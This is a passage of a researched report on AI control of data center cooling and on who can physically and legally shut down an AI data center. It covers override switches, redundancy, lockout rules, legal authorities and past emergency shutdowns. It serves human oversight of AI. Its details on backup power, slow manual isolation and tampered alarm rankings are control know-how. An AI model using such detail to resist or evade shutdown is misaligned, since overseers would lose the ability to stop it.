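The AI's recommendations had no effect until an operator flipped a switch. Control returned automatically to the ordinary rules if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted action. The researchers and Trane could each also switch the AI off by hand. In either case, Trane had to flip the switch again before the AI could resume control.

One of the AI's choices shows how hard it can be to judge when to step in. The chilled water limit was 45°F, but the AI learned that it could safely set a chiller to 47°F because the chiller's own sensor read two degrees higher than the sensor used for the limit. A technician who saw 47 on the screen could reasonably have switched the AI off, even though the water was within the limit.

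The system also needed a lot of human work. The engineers and building managers had to write 59 limits on what the AI could do and 24 on the conditions it could cause. The managers had never had to state their rules so exactly, and the limits sometimes contradicted each other, leaving the AI no permitted action. The engineers wrote their own rules for how many chillers to run instead of leaving that decision to the AI. They also found sensors that had stuck on one value, gave impossible readings or used the wrong units. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, by contrast, more than 90 percent of operators on average were very or mostly confident in their own data.

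*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the trial as two field experiments, not as a broad and lasting rollout. It also does not count Google's data center cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions bring the best results. Google may have used predictive control instead, which forecasts the effects of each setting and picks the best. An operator deciding whether to take over faces the same problem with either method.

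### What is running in 2025 and 2026

Meta is the clearest case of a large operator that has kept going. In a pilot that began in 2021, a learned model directly set how much air the fans supplied in one data center region. Over the first few years, it cut fan energy use by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent, according to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024). Meta trained the model on a physics-based simulation of the building to avoid experimenting on working servers. The simulation also allowed Meta to train the model on weather and loads the building had never experienced.

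In 2024 Meta was extending this method to its existing data centers, and its *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026) confirms that it still uses reinforcement learning for cooling. The published savings, however, come from halls cooled with outside air. Meta planned to use the method at its new AI data centers, but it may save less with liquid cooling, which involves different equipment.

Equinix, a large colocation operator, uses AI to make small airflow adjustments at several facilities, within limits meant to protect reliability. Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) describes a wider rollout as still under evaluation. Phaidra, which Jim Gao cofounded after his work on the Google system, sells AI control for cooling plants to other companies. It is unclear how many of Google's own sites use AI control today.

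| Where | Reported saving | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Google data center | 40% | Cooling energy during a test | Evans and Gao |
| Several Google data centers | 12%, rising to about 30% | Energy per unit of cooling, against past records | Gasparik and colleagues |
| Two commercial sites | 9% and 13% | Cooling plant energy, against tuned rules | Luo and colleagues |
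| One Meta region | 20% | Fan energy only | Meta |
| A production data center, in a 2025 study | 14% to 21% | Energy savings from learned control | *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* |

Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings from AI-controlled cooling aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. Google's 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark.

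All of these savings are in energy, not staff. Google's operators no longer have to do one tedious chore, and Equinix says its technicians are free to do more strategic work, but neither change is a reduction in the night crew.

### What operators say they would allow

In its 2026 survey, Uptime Institute asked data center operators which decisions they would let an adequately trained AI make, and received 613 answers. *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) had 630 answers to the same question.

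| Task | 2025 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% | −2 |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% | −5 |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Controlling equipment, such as setpoints within limits | 35% | 31% | −4 |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% | +3 |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% | +2 |
| None of these | 6% | 9% | +3 |

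Trust fell for three of the six tasks, stayed level for one and rose for two, although Donnellan and colleagues write that it fell for most. Even with random samples of about 600, chance could move the larger figures by up to five points in a year. The ranking of the tasks hardly changed and is more informative than the trend.

Operators are much more willing to let AI study the equipment than operate it. Fewer than a third would permit what Google did in 2018. Only 16 percent would let AI change the configuration of mechanical and electrical equipment, the item on this list closest to control over the power supply. Their caution makes sense, since 89 percent of operators in the 2026 survey who had suffered a damaging outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it.

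The survey measures what people say they would allow, not what runs in their buildings, and it didn't specify a type of AI, though the systems differ greatly. Trane's trial used a group of ten small neural networks that could change only a dozen settings on cooling equipment. A respondent who imagined a chatbot could reasonably refuse AI control that another, thinking of Trane's system, would accept. Most respondents also run conventional data centers, so their answers may not describe the companies building gigawatt AI campuses.

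They also expect less from AI than before. The share who expected it to reduce human error fell from 51 to 40 percent, and Donnellan and colleagues think this is probably a reaction to reports of AI mistakes in other businesses. About half expected higher staff productivity, but in 2025 only 22 percent named lower staffing as a benefit. Donnellan and colleagues concluded that most operators thought AI was unlikely to replace the people who run their facilities. Some respondents do that work themselves and may be reluctant to believe software could do it.

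An AI that can't control a breaker can still influence the technician who does, because ranking alarms affects what she looks at first and drafting procedures affects which switch she opens. Operators seem to regard reading alarms and drafting procedures as the safe uses of AI, but if the ranking is wrong or someone has tampered with it, a technician may make a bad decision and believe it was entirely her own.

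### Watching from somewhere else

Software can also reduce the number of people on site by letting a few people in a remote operations center monitor alarms from many data centers, much as operators in a distant control center can monitor several power plants.

Suppose ten sites each have one person watching alarms at all times. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five workers, so the ten sites need about 50. Two people on duty in a central room could watch all ten sites, which would take about 10 workers. This would eliminate about 40 jobs without using any AI, as long as the sensors, the network and the people in the central room were reliable.

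Telephone companies have long run equipment buildings with nobody inside, and so have operators of small data centers close to their customers. Microsoft went further in 2018, when it sealed more than 800 servers in a steel cylinder and left it for two years on the seabed off Scotland, where nobody could repair them. Microsoft reported that the servers failed at about one-eighth the rate of similar machines on land, and it has since ended the project.

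The seabed trial suggests that an operator can sometimes leave broken servers alone until it replaces the whole batch. That is less attractive for AI, because thousands of chips may work on one training run and a failed part can interrupt all of them. A rack of AI chips also costs far more than a rack of ordinary servers, so leaving one idle is more expensive. And a large campus has so much power and cooling equipment that some of it nearly always needs repair.

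Remote operation matters for an emergency shutdown because it leaves fewer people on site. If the network is down, or nobody trusts it, the two people on duty in the central room can only phone somebody and wait for them to drive to the site. By cutting the night staff who watched for problems, the operator would have saved money but also lost the people who could act by hand.

### Work that still needs hands

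Software has largely taken over monitoring and adjustment. It reads the sensors, adjusts the cooling, switches to backup power and increasingly ranks alarms by priority. People still do most of the work of isolating, repairing and replacing equipment.

Power equipment needs the most attention. In Donnellan and colleagues' survey, 56 percent of operators who had suffered an outage said power was the main cause of their most recent damaging outage. In a separate Uptime survey from 2026, UPS failures were the most common cause of power-related outages, at 39 percent, followed by transfer switches at 34 percent and generators at 28 percent. Software may detect a faulty UPS module weeks before it fails, but a technician has to replace it.

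Before that, someone has to isolate the equipment. A remote command can open a breaker, but the worker can't trust the control screen to show that the part is dead, because a sensor or status light may be wrong. She tests the part herself and locks the switch so nobody can close it while she works.

Replacing old servers at an AI site takes many hours of work. Operators in the 2026 survey keep a server for about 41 months on average. If Oracle kept the 400,000 or so chips planned for Abilene that long, with 72 in each rack, it would have to replace an average of about 135 racks a month. Each rack weighs well over a ton and has cables and cooling hoses to disconnect. Operators would probably replace a whole hall at a time, but the total work would be the same.

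Robots already do some physical jobs. Data centers have used them for decades to fetch and load backup tapes, which are all the same shape and sit in identical slots. Patrol robots can read gauges and look for leaks or hot spots. Server work is harder to automate because cables get in the way, parts come from several makers, and repairs often turn up something unexpected.

Operators could remove some of that variety by designing racks for robots, with connectors they can reach and release. Hyperscale operators design much of their own hardware and build many similar halls, so they are in the best position to try. UPS and switchgear repairs would be harder to automate, because they are less frequent and a mistake can kill someone or cut power to a hall.

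The clearest sign that robots were replacing technicians would be a crew that stayed smaller for several years at the same site, while the site drew the same amount of power. Comparing different sites could mislead, because larger ones need fewer workers per megawatt anyway. An operator could also publish how many repairs its robots attempted and how many they finished without human help. Videos of a robot swapping one server in a demonstration hall would be much weaker evidence.

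Another sign could be customers and insurers accepting large sites with nobody there at night on the same terms as staffed ones. They would be risking their own money on remote control and robots being enough.

Job postings are weaker evidence, because rapid construction can increase them even while each new site needs fewer people. Indeed Hiring Lab found a rise in data center postings, which for now gives no sign of falling demand for workers.

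## Who is able and allowed to cut the power

Isolating electrical equipment is one of the jobs still done by people rather than software. Deliberately shutting down a data center takes the same skill, but much more of it than a repair does, because the building is designed to keep running when a technician isolates one UPS unit to repair it.

### Why opening one breaker usually stops nothing

Data centers have more power equipment than they need, which engineers call *redundancy*. N is the amount a hall needs at full load. If N is four UPS units, an *N+1* hall has five, so any one of them can fail or go out of service. A *2N* hall has eight, in two separate sets that can each carry the whole hall. In a 2026 survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 44 percent of operators most commonly used 2N for power equipment and 40 percent most commonly used N+1. High costs and a lack of space may push newer,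 high-density halls toward N+1, so an AI hall may have less spare equipment than an older one.

In a 2N hall, each server usually has at least two power supplies, one connected to each set of power equipment. When a technician opens a breaker on one set, the other takes over the full load. In an N+1 hall, the four remaining UPS units share the fifth unit's load. Either way, an alarm sounds and the computers keep working.

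The batteries and standby generators make up for a loss of grid power in the same way. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) discusses an event in Virginia in which the grid lost more than 3 GW of data center demand. The grid's operators saw the demand disappear, but the computers were probably still running on backup power. So someone outside the fence can't tell from the utility's meter whether a data center is off.

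### A rack, a hall and a campus

As long as the AI company trusts its software, it can stop any number of its own computers by ending their jobs or shutting the servers down remotely. Who can stop them by hand depends on how much of the site has to be shut down.

| Scale | Approximate size | Who can act on site | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack | 0.1 MW | A server technician | Can act only on the racks her employer looks after |
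| Hall | 15 MW | Critical facilities technicians | Need a procedure, approval and time |
| Campus | Hundreds of MW | Facilities staff, any turbine crew and the utility, together | Work for different companies |

In the reference design described earlier, each hall has about six power blocks and a 500 MW campus has 200. If we assume two technicians take 15 minutes to isolate a block safely, they would need about an hour and a half for a hall and 50 hours for the campus, or 10 hours if five pairs worked at once. Staff could act faster by opening a breaker higher up the chain that feeds several blocks, but the backup in each of those blocks would then start.

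A turbine operator may not be qualified to work on the equipment in the data halls. J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of safety compliance guides, points out that the same worker can be qualified on some equipment in a workplace and unqualified on the rest.

### Permission to operate the equipment

OSHA's rules for power plants and power lines set out the training a worker needs to be a qualified person, including how to determine the voltage of exposed live parts and how close it is safe to get to them. OSHA also requires employers to check at least once a year that each employee follows the safety rules. A company that hires an experienced turbine operator must still make sure she is qualified on its own machines.

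The Code of Federal Regulations' *Selection and use of work practices* (2022) requires employers to de-energize live parts before anyone works on or near them. An employer can leave the parts on only if it can show that switching them off would create more danger, or would be infeasible because of the equipment's design or the way the site operates.

Data center operators have long relied on the second exception, because shutting down a panel also shuts down everything it feeds. Conn, a lawyer who advises employers, wrote in an undated post that OSHA had begun citing data centers in the Northeast for using it too freely. Some manufacturers sell "hot swappable" units that workers can plug into a live busway, an electrified track that can feed rows of racks. In August 2025, in response to a question, OSHA (2025) said that plugging one in counts as work near live parts, so the employer must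 de-energize the busway first unless it can prove that an exception applies.

Workers who need a part to stay without power use *lockout and tagout*. They lock the breaker or switch that isolates the part and attach a tag that forbids anyone to operate it. A qualified person then checks that the part has no power, partly because another source could be feeding it. Normally only the worker who attached a lock may take it off. If she has left the site, the employer can have another qualified person remove the lock, but must make sure she knows it is gone before she starts work there again.

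A lock therefore gives a technician some control over when the power comes back, but only while she or her colleagues are exposed to the equipment. If she put a lock on a breaker just to keep a hall switched off, the safety rule would give her no right to leave it there.

Most operators' own rules also require a *method of procedure*, a document for one job that lists each step, the reading to expect afterward, how to undo the step if something goes wrong, and who has approved the work. A technician or vendor usually drafts it, and the facility manager reviews it, sometimes with an engineer. In a colocation building, tenants may get notice or a chance to object. Approval can take days or weeks. During the work, one person often reads out the steps while another carries them out.

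Operators also write emergency procedures, but these mostly cover equipment failures and restoring power. A technician told to shut down a data hall that is working normally may find no written procedure for it, and she is trained not to improvise.

Operators are strict about who may cut the power because mistakes are expensive. Donnellan and colleagues asked 77 operators that had had a significant outage how much their worst one cost. For 71 percent it was at least $100,000, and for 19 percent it was more than $1 million.

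### Emergency power-off

Some data halls have an emergency power-off control, often a covered button near an exit, that disconnects the whole room. The National Electrical Code, a model code that most US states have adopted in some edition, doesn't require one in every data center. Its Article 645 allows more flexible wiring in computer rooms if, among other things, designers provide a way to disconnect the computers and the room's own cooling. Authorized staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls. Designers who follow the ordinary wiring rules can leave the button out, and many operators prefer that because someone could press it by accident.

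Article 645 also lets the operator of a room that runs critical operations do without the remote control if it meets several conditions. These include having an approved procedure for cutting the power and keeping qualified staff continuously available to meet firefighters and advise them how to do it. An operator that relies on this exception can't leave the building unstaffed at night and monitor it from another state.

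An emergency power-off button cuts power to a room or a zone, so a large campus would need many of them. Pressing one isn't enough to make equipment safe to work on under the federal rule, which doesn't accept a push button as the only means of de-energizing a circuit. Almost anyone in the room can press the button, but operators provide it for fires and other dangers to people. An employee who pressed it because she objected to what the computers were doing would have to justify doing so to her employer.

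### The right to stop a job

Many construction, energy and data center companies have policies that give everyone on site, often including contract workers, *stop-work authority*. A worker who thinks a job is unsafe can halt it without asking first, and the supervisor is supposed to resolve the problem before anyone continues.

The legal right to refuse dangerous work is narrower. A Labor Department rule protects an employee who refuses a task in good faith if a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury and there is no time to get the danger removed through normal enforcement. Where possible, the employee must first have asked the employer to fix it. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld the rule in a case about two maintenance workers who refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor. A colleague had fallen through the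 screen to his death less than two weeks earlier.

Neither version gives a worker the right to shut down the business. She may refuse to expose herself to a danger, which in most cases means leaving the equipment alone. If a technician stops a repair on a live panel, the panel stays live and the hall keeps running while people argue about the repair. The right to refuse a task doesn't cover cutting the power, because that requires doing something to her employer's property.

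There is an exception if a colleague is receiving an electric shock. A technician who can safely open the breaker should then do so at once, and no sensible employer would punish her for the outage. The case is different if she thinks the AI system running in the hall is dangerous to the public. That danger isn't a hazard of her job, she probably has no special knowledge of it, and her employer may disagree with her. If she cut the power on her own judgment, she could lose her job, and the owner might sue her or ask prosecutors to charge her with damaging or interfering with its property.

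### Owners, landlords and tenants

Anyone outside the crew needs a legal basis to order the power shut off, which for the companies on a campus is usually ownership or a contract. An owner that runs its own hall can order its employees to shut it down for almost any lawful reason. If a facility manager runs the hall, the owner's right to order a shutdown depends on the management agreement, which normally requires the manager to follow the owner's reasonable instructions.

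A tenant can switch off its own computers at any time. It may also have the right to get the power to its own space disconnected, but the landlord can refuse to disconnect equipment that other tenants share. A technician who ignores a tenant's phone call doesn't break the lease, but her employer may break it by telling her to ignore the call.

A landlord can't always cut off a tenant's power either. In Texas, a commercial landlord may not interrupt electricity that the tenant pays the utility for directly, except for repairs, construction or an emergency, or if the lease allows it. If Oracle pays a utility directly for some of the grid power at Abilene, its landlord could cut off that power only in those cases.

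### Utilities and grid operators

Utilities can disconnect customers to protect the grid or prevent an immediate danger, under state law and their agreements with those customers. Texas has unusually specific rules for data centers. Its *S.B. No. 6*, which became law in 2025, requires that large loads connected after December 31, 2025 can be cut off if the grid is so short of power that utilities have to disconnect customers. The utility and the customer must install any equipment needed for this before the site connects. These requirements apply to loads of 75 MW or more, according to Utility Dive. Any part of the Abilene site that was connected to the grid by the end of 2025 would be exempt.

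Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* calls this power a "kill switch", but it cuts only the connection to the grid. Another part of the law covers customers whose backup generators can carry at least half their load. In an emergency, ERCOT, the company that runs most of the Texas grid, can tell the utility to make such a customer either start its generators or reduce its load. A customer that starts its generators can leave its computers running.

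In July 2026, the Texas utility commission applied the law to a 260 MW data center that Crusoe is developing beside a wind farm. The site must be able to drop its full load within 30 minutes in a grid emergency, by physically opening breakers if necessary, Utility Dive reports. ERCOT should give an hour's notice when practicable. Crusoe and Ensign, which plans to run the site, had said that forcing the entire site offline would be disproportionate. Chris Talley, a cofounder of GridTracker, thinks the order effectively requires the site to have full backup power.

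An engineer who lives ninety minutes away cannot arrive within thirty minutes, so to comply, the operator needs either a trained person on site at all times or remote controls that will work during a grid emergency.

Grid operators outside Texas have less power over data centers. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio, and in Washington, D.C., proposed letting some large customers connect sooner if they agreed to cut their use ahead of grid emergencies. T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected the plan in October 2026, partly because it would intrude on the states' authority over retail customers. Even in Texas, E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* reports, data centers have argued that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers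 of any size.

### Firefighters, inspectors and judges

A fire officer has the most direct authority over the technician at the switch. The International Fire Code, another model code that many states and cities adopt, lets the officer in charge direct whatever operations are necessary to control a fire or other emergency, and forbids people at the scene to disobey lawful commands. The order binds the technician herself, and the officer may give it to her in person. Firefighters usually don't operate a data center's high-voltage equipment, so they need her or the utility to do it. Their authority depends on an emergency and generally ends with it.

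A federal workplace safety inspector can't close a site. If OSHA finds an imminent danger and the employer won't remove it, the Labor Department can ask a federal court for an order under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Some states give inspectors more power. In California, an inspector who finds an imminent hazard can ban the use of the equipment on the spot by attaching a notice to it.

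Environmental regulators mostly act through permits and written orders to the company running the source of pollution, as Mississippi did with the turbines at Southaven. The Clean Air Act also lets the US Environmental Protection Agency sue to stop pollution that presents an imminent and substantial danger. If a lawsuit would take too long, the agency can issue its own order, which lasts up to 60 days unless the agency then goes to court. The order could stop turbines or diesel generators, but the data halls could keep running on any grid power they had.

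Judges can order a company to shut something down, sometimes within hours. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a federal court can issue a temporary restraining order, normally for up to 14 days, without first hearing the other side. The order binds the company, its officers, employees and agents, and others who knowingly act with them, if they have actual notice of it. A contract technician who knew that a judge had ordered the turbines off, but restarted them because her supervisor told her to, could be in contempt of court. In practice, the order goes to the company's lawyers, and she would usually hear about it from her supervisor.

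### Emergency powers

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary require companies to generate, deliver or transmit electricity during a war or a power emergency. In January 2026, the Department of Energy used this power to let PJM order backup generators at data centers and other large sites to run as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of grid alert (Department of Energy, *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)*, 2026). The department issued similar orders in May, July, September and October.

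E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts* quotes PJM's request to direct customers with backup generators "to rely on power generated by those facilities". The orders were meant to free up grid power for other customers while the data centers kept their computers running on diesel.

Such an order passes through several companies. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23*, from May, directs PJM and the backup generators to comply, and allows PJM to call on the local utilities to carry it out. The utility contacts the data center company. A manager there instructs a supervisor, and the supervisor instructs the technician, who may never learn that the instruction came from a federal order.

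PJM has rarely needed this power. In July, it was "nearly compelled" to use the generators, according to the Department of Energy. During the October order, PJM said its own alert did not require customers to act, according to The National's *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (2026). Backup generators did run in February, when three federal orders helped Florida through exceptional cold, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

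State and federal orders to run a generator also treat pollution limits differently. The Texas law doesn't allow a customer to break an emissions limit when it starts its backup generator, so a technician who follows a state order could put her employer in breach of its permit. Under the Federal Power Act, a company that has to break an environmental rule to obey a section 202(c) order has not legally violated that rule.

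A president who wanted an AI data center switched off because of what its computers were doing would be on weaker legal ground. Congress wrote section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to keep electricity flowing. Section 215A of the same act allows emergency orders to protect the grid from cyberattacks and other threats, so it might apply if an AI system were attacking the grid. Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close or take over some communications facilities in wartime or under threat of war, but lawyers disagree about how far it covers the internet. A president who acted without a statute would risk losing in court, as President Truman did in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when the Supreme Court ruled that he could not seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

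### A comparison with Britain

British inspectors and ministers can act more directly. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an inspector who believes an activity risks serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice on whoever controls it. The notice can take effect immediately, without a court order, and an appeal doesn't automatically suspend it. Ignoring it is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. In an energy emergency, the Energy Act 1976 lets ministers regulate or prohibit the use of electricity as well as its production and supply.

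British employees also have a broader right to act. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects an employee from dismissal for taking appropriate steps to protect herself or other people from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a case about a chef who refused to cook chicken he thought was unfit to eat, an appeal tribunal held that "other people" can include members of the public. A British technician who opened a breaker to protect the public could try to claim this protection, but she would have to persuade a tribunal that the danger was imminent and that cutting the power was an appropriate response.

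### Who may order what

In the United States, the main sources of outside orders compare as follows.

| Who gives the order | What they can order | Legal basis | Whom it binds | How it reaches the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner or tenant | Shutdown of its own space, within the contract | Property rights and contracts | The companies that signed | Manager to supervisor to technician |
| Utility or grid operator | Disconnection from the grid, sometimes a switch to backup | State law and the connection agreement | The customer company | The utility's own breakers, or a call to the site |
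| Fire officer | Whatever the emergency requires | State and local fire codes | Anyone at the scene | In person |
| Workplace safety regulator | An end to an imminent danger, usually through a court | Occupational Safety and Health Act, state law | The employer | Through the company, or a notice on the equipment in some states |
| Environmental regulator | Limits on turbines and generators, or their shutdown | Clean Air Act, permits and state law | The operator of the source | A written order to the company |
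| Judge | Whatever the law in the case supports | The court's power to issue injunctions | The parties, and staff and agents who know of the order | Through the company's lawyers |
| Energy secretary | Running generators in an emergency | Federal Power Act | The grid operator and the generators the order covers | Through the grid operator and the utility |

Only the fire officer normally speaks to the technician directly. Nearly all other orders reach her through her employer, though the utility can open its own breaker instead.

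### When client and employer disagree

For a contract worker, the last step in that chain involves two companies. Suppose a facility management firm employs a technician in a hall that its client operates. If the client's night manager tells her to shut the hall down and her own supervisor tells her not to, she is normally expected to follow her supervisor, because her employer directs her work, and let the two companies settle it. The client can call the firm's duty manager, use any step-in rights in the contract, or send a qualified employee of its own. Some contracts put the client's manager in charge of daily work, and then his instruction may be enough if the site has a procedure for the job.

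If a contractor's supervisor tells an employee to shut down a data hall and the client tells her to leave it alone, she should leave it alone. Her employer can take her off the job, but neither of them has the right to operate the client's equipment against the client's wishes.

She therefore needs both companies' agreement to cut the power, even if the law treats them as her joint employers.

But she should stop a dangerous job if either company tells her to, and she can stop it herself if neither does. She should also obey a fire officer's lawful command to cut the power, even if both companies object, and tell them as soon as she can.

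A worker who gets conflicting orders from two companies may lose her badge or her job, whichever company she disobeys. The law gives her some protection against dismissal if she refused a task because of a real danger to herself, but very little if she simply picked the wrong side in a dispute between the companies.

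## What people have done when asked to shut down

Nobody seems to have measured how data center staff choose between conflicting orders. There appear to be no published surveys or observational studies of whether they would cut the power to a working hall if told to. Operators may know more from their own drills, but they don't publish the results.

The closest evidence comes from emergencies in data centers, power grids, oil rigs and telephone companies, and from experiments on obedience. Most of these emergencies are on record because they went badly and somebody investigated, so the records probably make people look slower and more confused than they usually are.

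### When firefighters want the power off

A fire is the most likely reason for an outsider to ask a data center to cut its power, because firefighters risk electrocution if they spray water on live equipment. The best-documented case is a March 2021 fire that destroyed one building and damaged others at a Strasbourg site run by the French cloud company OVH. The official French investigation report, BEA-RI's *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), includes a detailed timeline.

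| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:35 a.m. | The alarm sounds, with one guard and two technicians on site |
| 12:42 a.m. | OVH calls the fire service |
| About 1:00 a.m. | Firefighters arrive and ask for the power to be off |
| 1:13 a.m. | OVH's staff cut the backup supply in the burning building |
| 1:28 a.m. | They cut it in three other buildings |
| 1:50 a.m. | The local grid operator cuts the site's supply from a distance |
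| 2:14 a.m. | The burning building still has power |
| About 2:30 a.m. | The site is electrically safe, by BEA-RI's estimate |

It took about an hour and a half to make the site safe, and some power may have remained until 3:28, based on the fire service's log. The whole building was on fire by 2:00 a.m.

In BEA-RI's account, nobody refused to cut the power, but the site had no main cut-off that people could easily reach in a fire, and OVH had no emergency procedure for cutting the power. The standby generators would have started automatically, so OVH's staff had to disable them, and the batteries then kept supplying power for about 20 minutes. Before its crew arrived, the grid operator said they could not disconnect the building at the building's substation because OVH owned it. By the time the crew got there, the fire had made the substation too dangerous to use.

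In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) pointed out that cutting a data center's power directly affects thousands of customers. The company had since introduced emergency shutdown procedures, rewritten its electrical documents so that fire crews could follow them, and invited local fire services to visit every site. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that a fire in one would not require switching off the others.

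In October 2022, a battery caught fire at a data center run by SK C&C in Pangyo, near Seoul. Baek (2022), in *Kakao, SK C&C expected to clash over compensation for messenger service outage*, reports that firefighters first used gas, which didn't contain the fire. An hour and a half after the fire started, they asked SK C&C to shut off the power so that they could use water, and the company did so for the entire building.

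The main loser was a tenant, Kakao, whose messaging service is used across South Korea. SK C&C said it had explained the situation to Kakao and asked for its understanding, but Kakao said SK C&C had simply informed it. Either way, Kakao doesn't seem to have had a veto, and the two companies argued about compensation afterward.

Kakao took more than 127 hours to recover fully, according to Cha, in *Ministry of Science and ICT*, a report on the government's findings. Investigators found that SK C&C had a fire manual but no detailed plan and no realistic drills. They told the company to set up a way to cut power to one zone without anyone entering the burning area. A fire service official said at the briefing that his agency had only just drafted a procedure for data center fires, according to Cha, in *[Q&A] Lee Jong-ho*.

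The South Korean government's own data center in Daejeon, by contrast, resisted firefighters' efforts to put out a fire in September 2025, which started while contractors were replacing batteries. State auditors later found that the center had asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment because it might damage the computer network, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The fire took about 10 hours to control, and Asia Economy's *Occurred While Power Was Being Cut Off for Battery Replacement* attributed the slow response partly to fear of losing national data.

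The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, about six times the center's own estimate. They also found that the main contractor had passed the work to another company, which passed it to two unlicensed firms, and that those firms hadn't turned off the power to the battery rack. Five months earlier, a center official had turned away fire inspectors because the server rooms were a security zone. It isn't clear whether a technician or a senior official asked the firefighters to hold back water.

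After the strikes on Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, the local fire department "shut off power to the facility and generators", according to an Amazon statement quoted in Khaleej Times' *Amazon data centre in UAE confirms fire incident, services impacted*. Amazon then had to wait for permission to switch the power back on. The company didn't say whether firefighters worked the equipment themselves or told its staff to do it.

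These cases suggest that data center staff will usually cut the power for firefighters, though perhaps slowly. But a fire makes the order easy to accept, because everyone can see the danger, the fire is already destroying some equipment, and the fire officer takes responsibility for the decision. A technician told to switch off a hall that is working normally has none of these reasons to agree.

### Control rooms that disconnect customers

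Electric utilities are a closer comparison, because their control room staff sometimes have to cut off power to customers whose own equipment is working. Engineers call this *load shedding*.

On July 13, 1977, lightning disabled several of the lines that supplied New York City. Dispatchers at the power pool that coordinated the state's utilities repeatedly told Con Edison, the city's utility, to shed load, by which they meant disconnecting whole neighborhoods at once. Con Edison's operators first lowered the voltage across the system, which their procedures also counted as shedding load but which saved far less power. When an operator finally tried to disconnect customers, the attempt failed. The whole city went dark about an hour after the first strike.

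The two control rooms had used the same words to mean different things. "Shut down the hall" could be misunderstood in a similar way, since a tenant might mean ending the computing jobs, while a technician might take it to mean turning off the servers or opening the breakers.

On August 14, 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed, so its control room didn't realize how many lines it was losing. The US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) concluded that the company could probably have prevented the blackout that followed, which affected about 50 million people, by cutting off around 1,500 MW of demand near Cleveland and Akron in time. The task force recommended that the authorities protect operators who disconnect customers under approved guidelines from lawsuits and retaliation, evidently because it thought fear of blame could delay the decision.

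The Texas blackout of February 2021 shows how fast people can act on an order they expect. Early on February 15, the state's grid came within about five minutes of collapse because extreme cold had shut down many power plants. ERCOT, the grid operator, ordered utilities to cut off customers, and they disconnected roughly 10,000 MW within an hour. The total later reached 20,000 MW, the largest deliberate blackout in American history. Millions of people lost heating in freezing weather, and more than 200 people died in the storm and its aftermath.

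The staff who carried out those orders knew the orders would hurt people, and there is no sign that any control room refused. The instruction came from a familiar organization, through a channel they used every day and in a form they had practiced. Most of them also disconnected customers by remote control, without seeing them. The Texas utilities' staff worked for employers that had long-standing agreements with ERCOT, whereas a data center technician may never have spoken to the company asking for the shutdown.

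### Waiting for somebody to approve it

In both of the following disasters, workers on oil platforms had to decide whether to stop something expensive.

Piper Alpha, a platform in the British North Sea, exploded on July 6, 1988. Two neighboring platforms, Claymore and Tartan, sent oil into the same pipeline system. Their crews knew about the explosion but kept pumping, and the pressure helped push oil back toward the fire. Stopping production was costly because restarting it could take days.

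*The Public Inquiry into the Piper Alpha Disaster* (Cullen, 1990) examines what the managers of two other platforms, Claymore and Tartan, did during the emergency. Claymore's manager kept production going while he sought information and advice from shore, although a senior colleague urged him to stop. Tartan's manager also delayed. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the inquiry, had the impression that nobody had prepared either man for an emergency of this kind. Both men were present and in charge of their platforms, and they were able and largely allowed to stop the flow. They hesitated because the emergency was on someone else's platform.

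On Piper Alpha itself, the manager never gave an order to evacuate. Many of the men gathered in the living quarters, as they had been trained to do, and waited for instructions or helicopters. The disaster killed 167 people, and many of the 61 survivors had decided for themselves to climb down or jump into the sea.

On the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, it was unclear who was in charge when gas from the well exploded on April 20, 2010. BP had hired Transocean, which owned and ran the rig, to drill the well. A Transocean manager led the rig while it was attached to the well, and the captain led it when it was moving or in an emergency. When the gas exploded, the rig was both attached and in an emergency.

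The Deepwater Horizon's crew had a system that could disconnect the rig from the well. Chris Pleasant, a subsea engineer, went to the bridge to use it. He testified that the captain told him to calm down and said they were not disconnecting, but that he pressed the button anyway. Another witness remembered him waiting for permission, which the rig's manager then gave. BP's investigators put the attempt about seven minutes after the first explosion. It failed, probably because the explosions had already damaged the controls.

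*Deep Water*, the 2011 report of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, described the confusion, and Coast Guard investigators criticized the divided command. A faster decision might not have saved the rig, where 11 people died. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2010 that a young officer on the bridge sent a distress call without asking, and the captain rebuked her for doing it without his authority.

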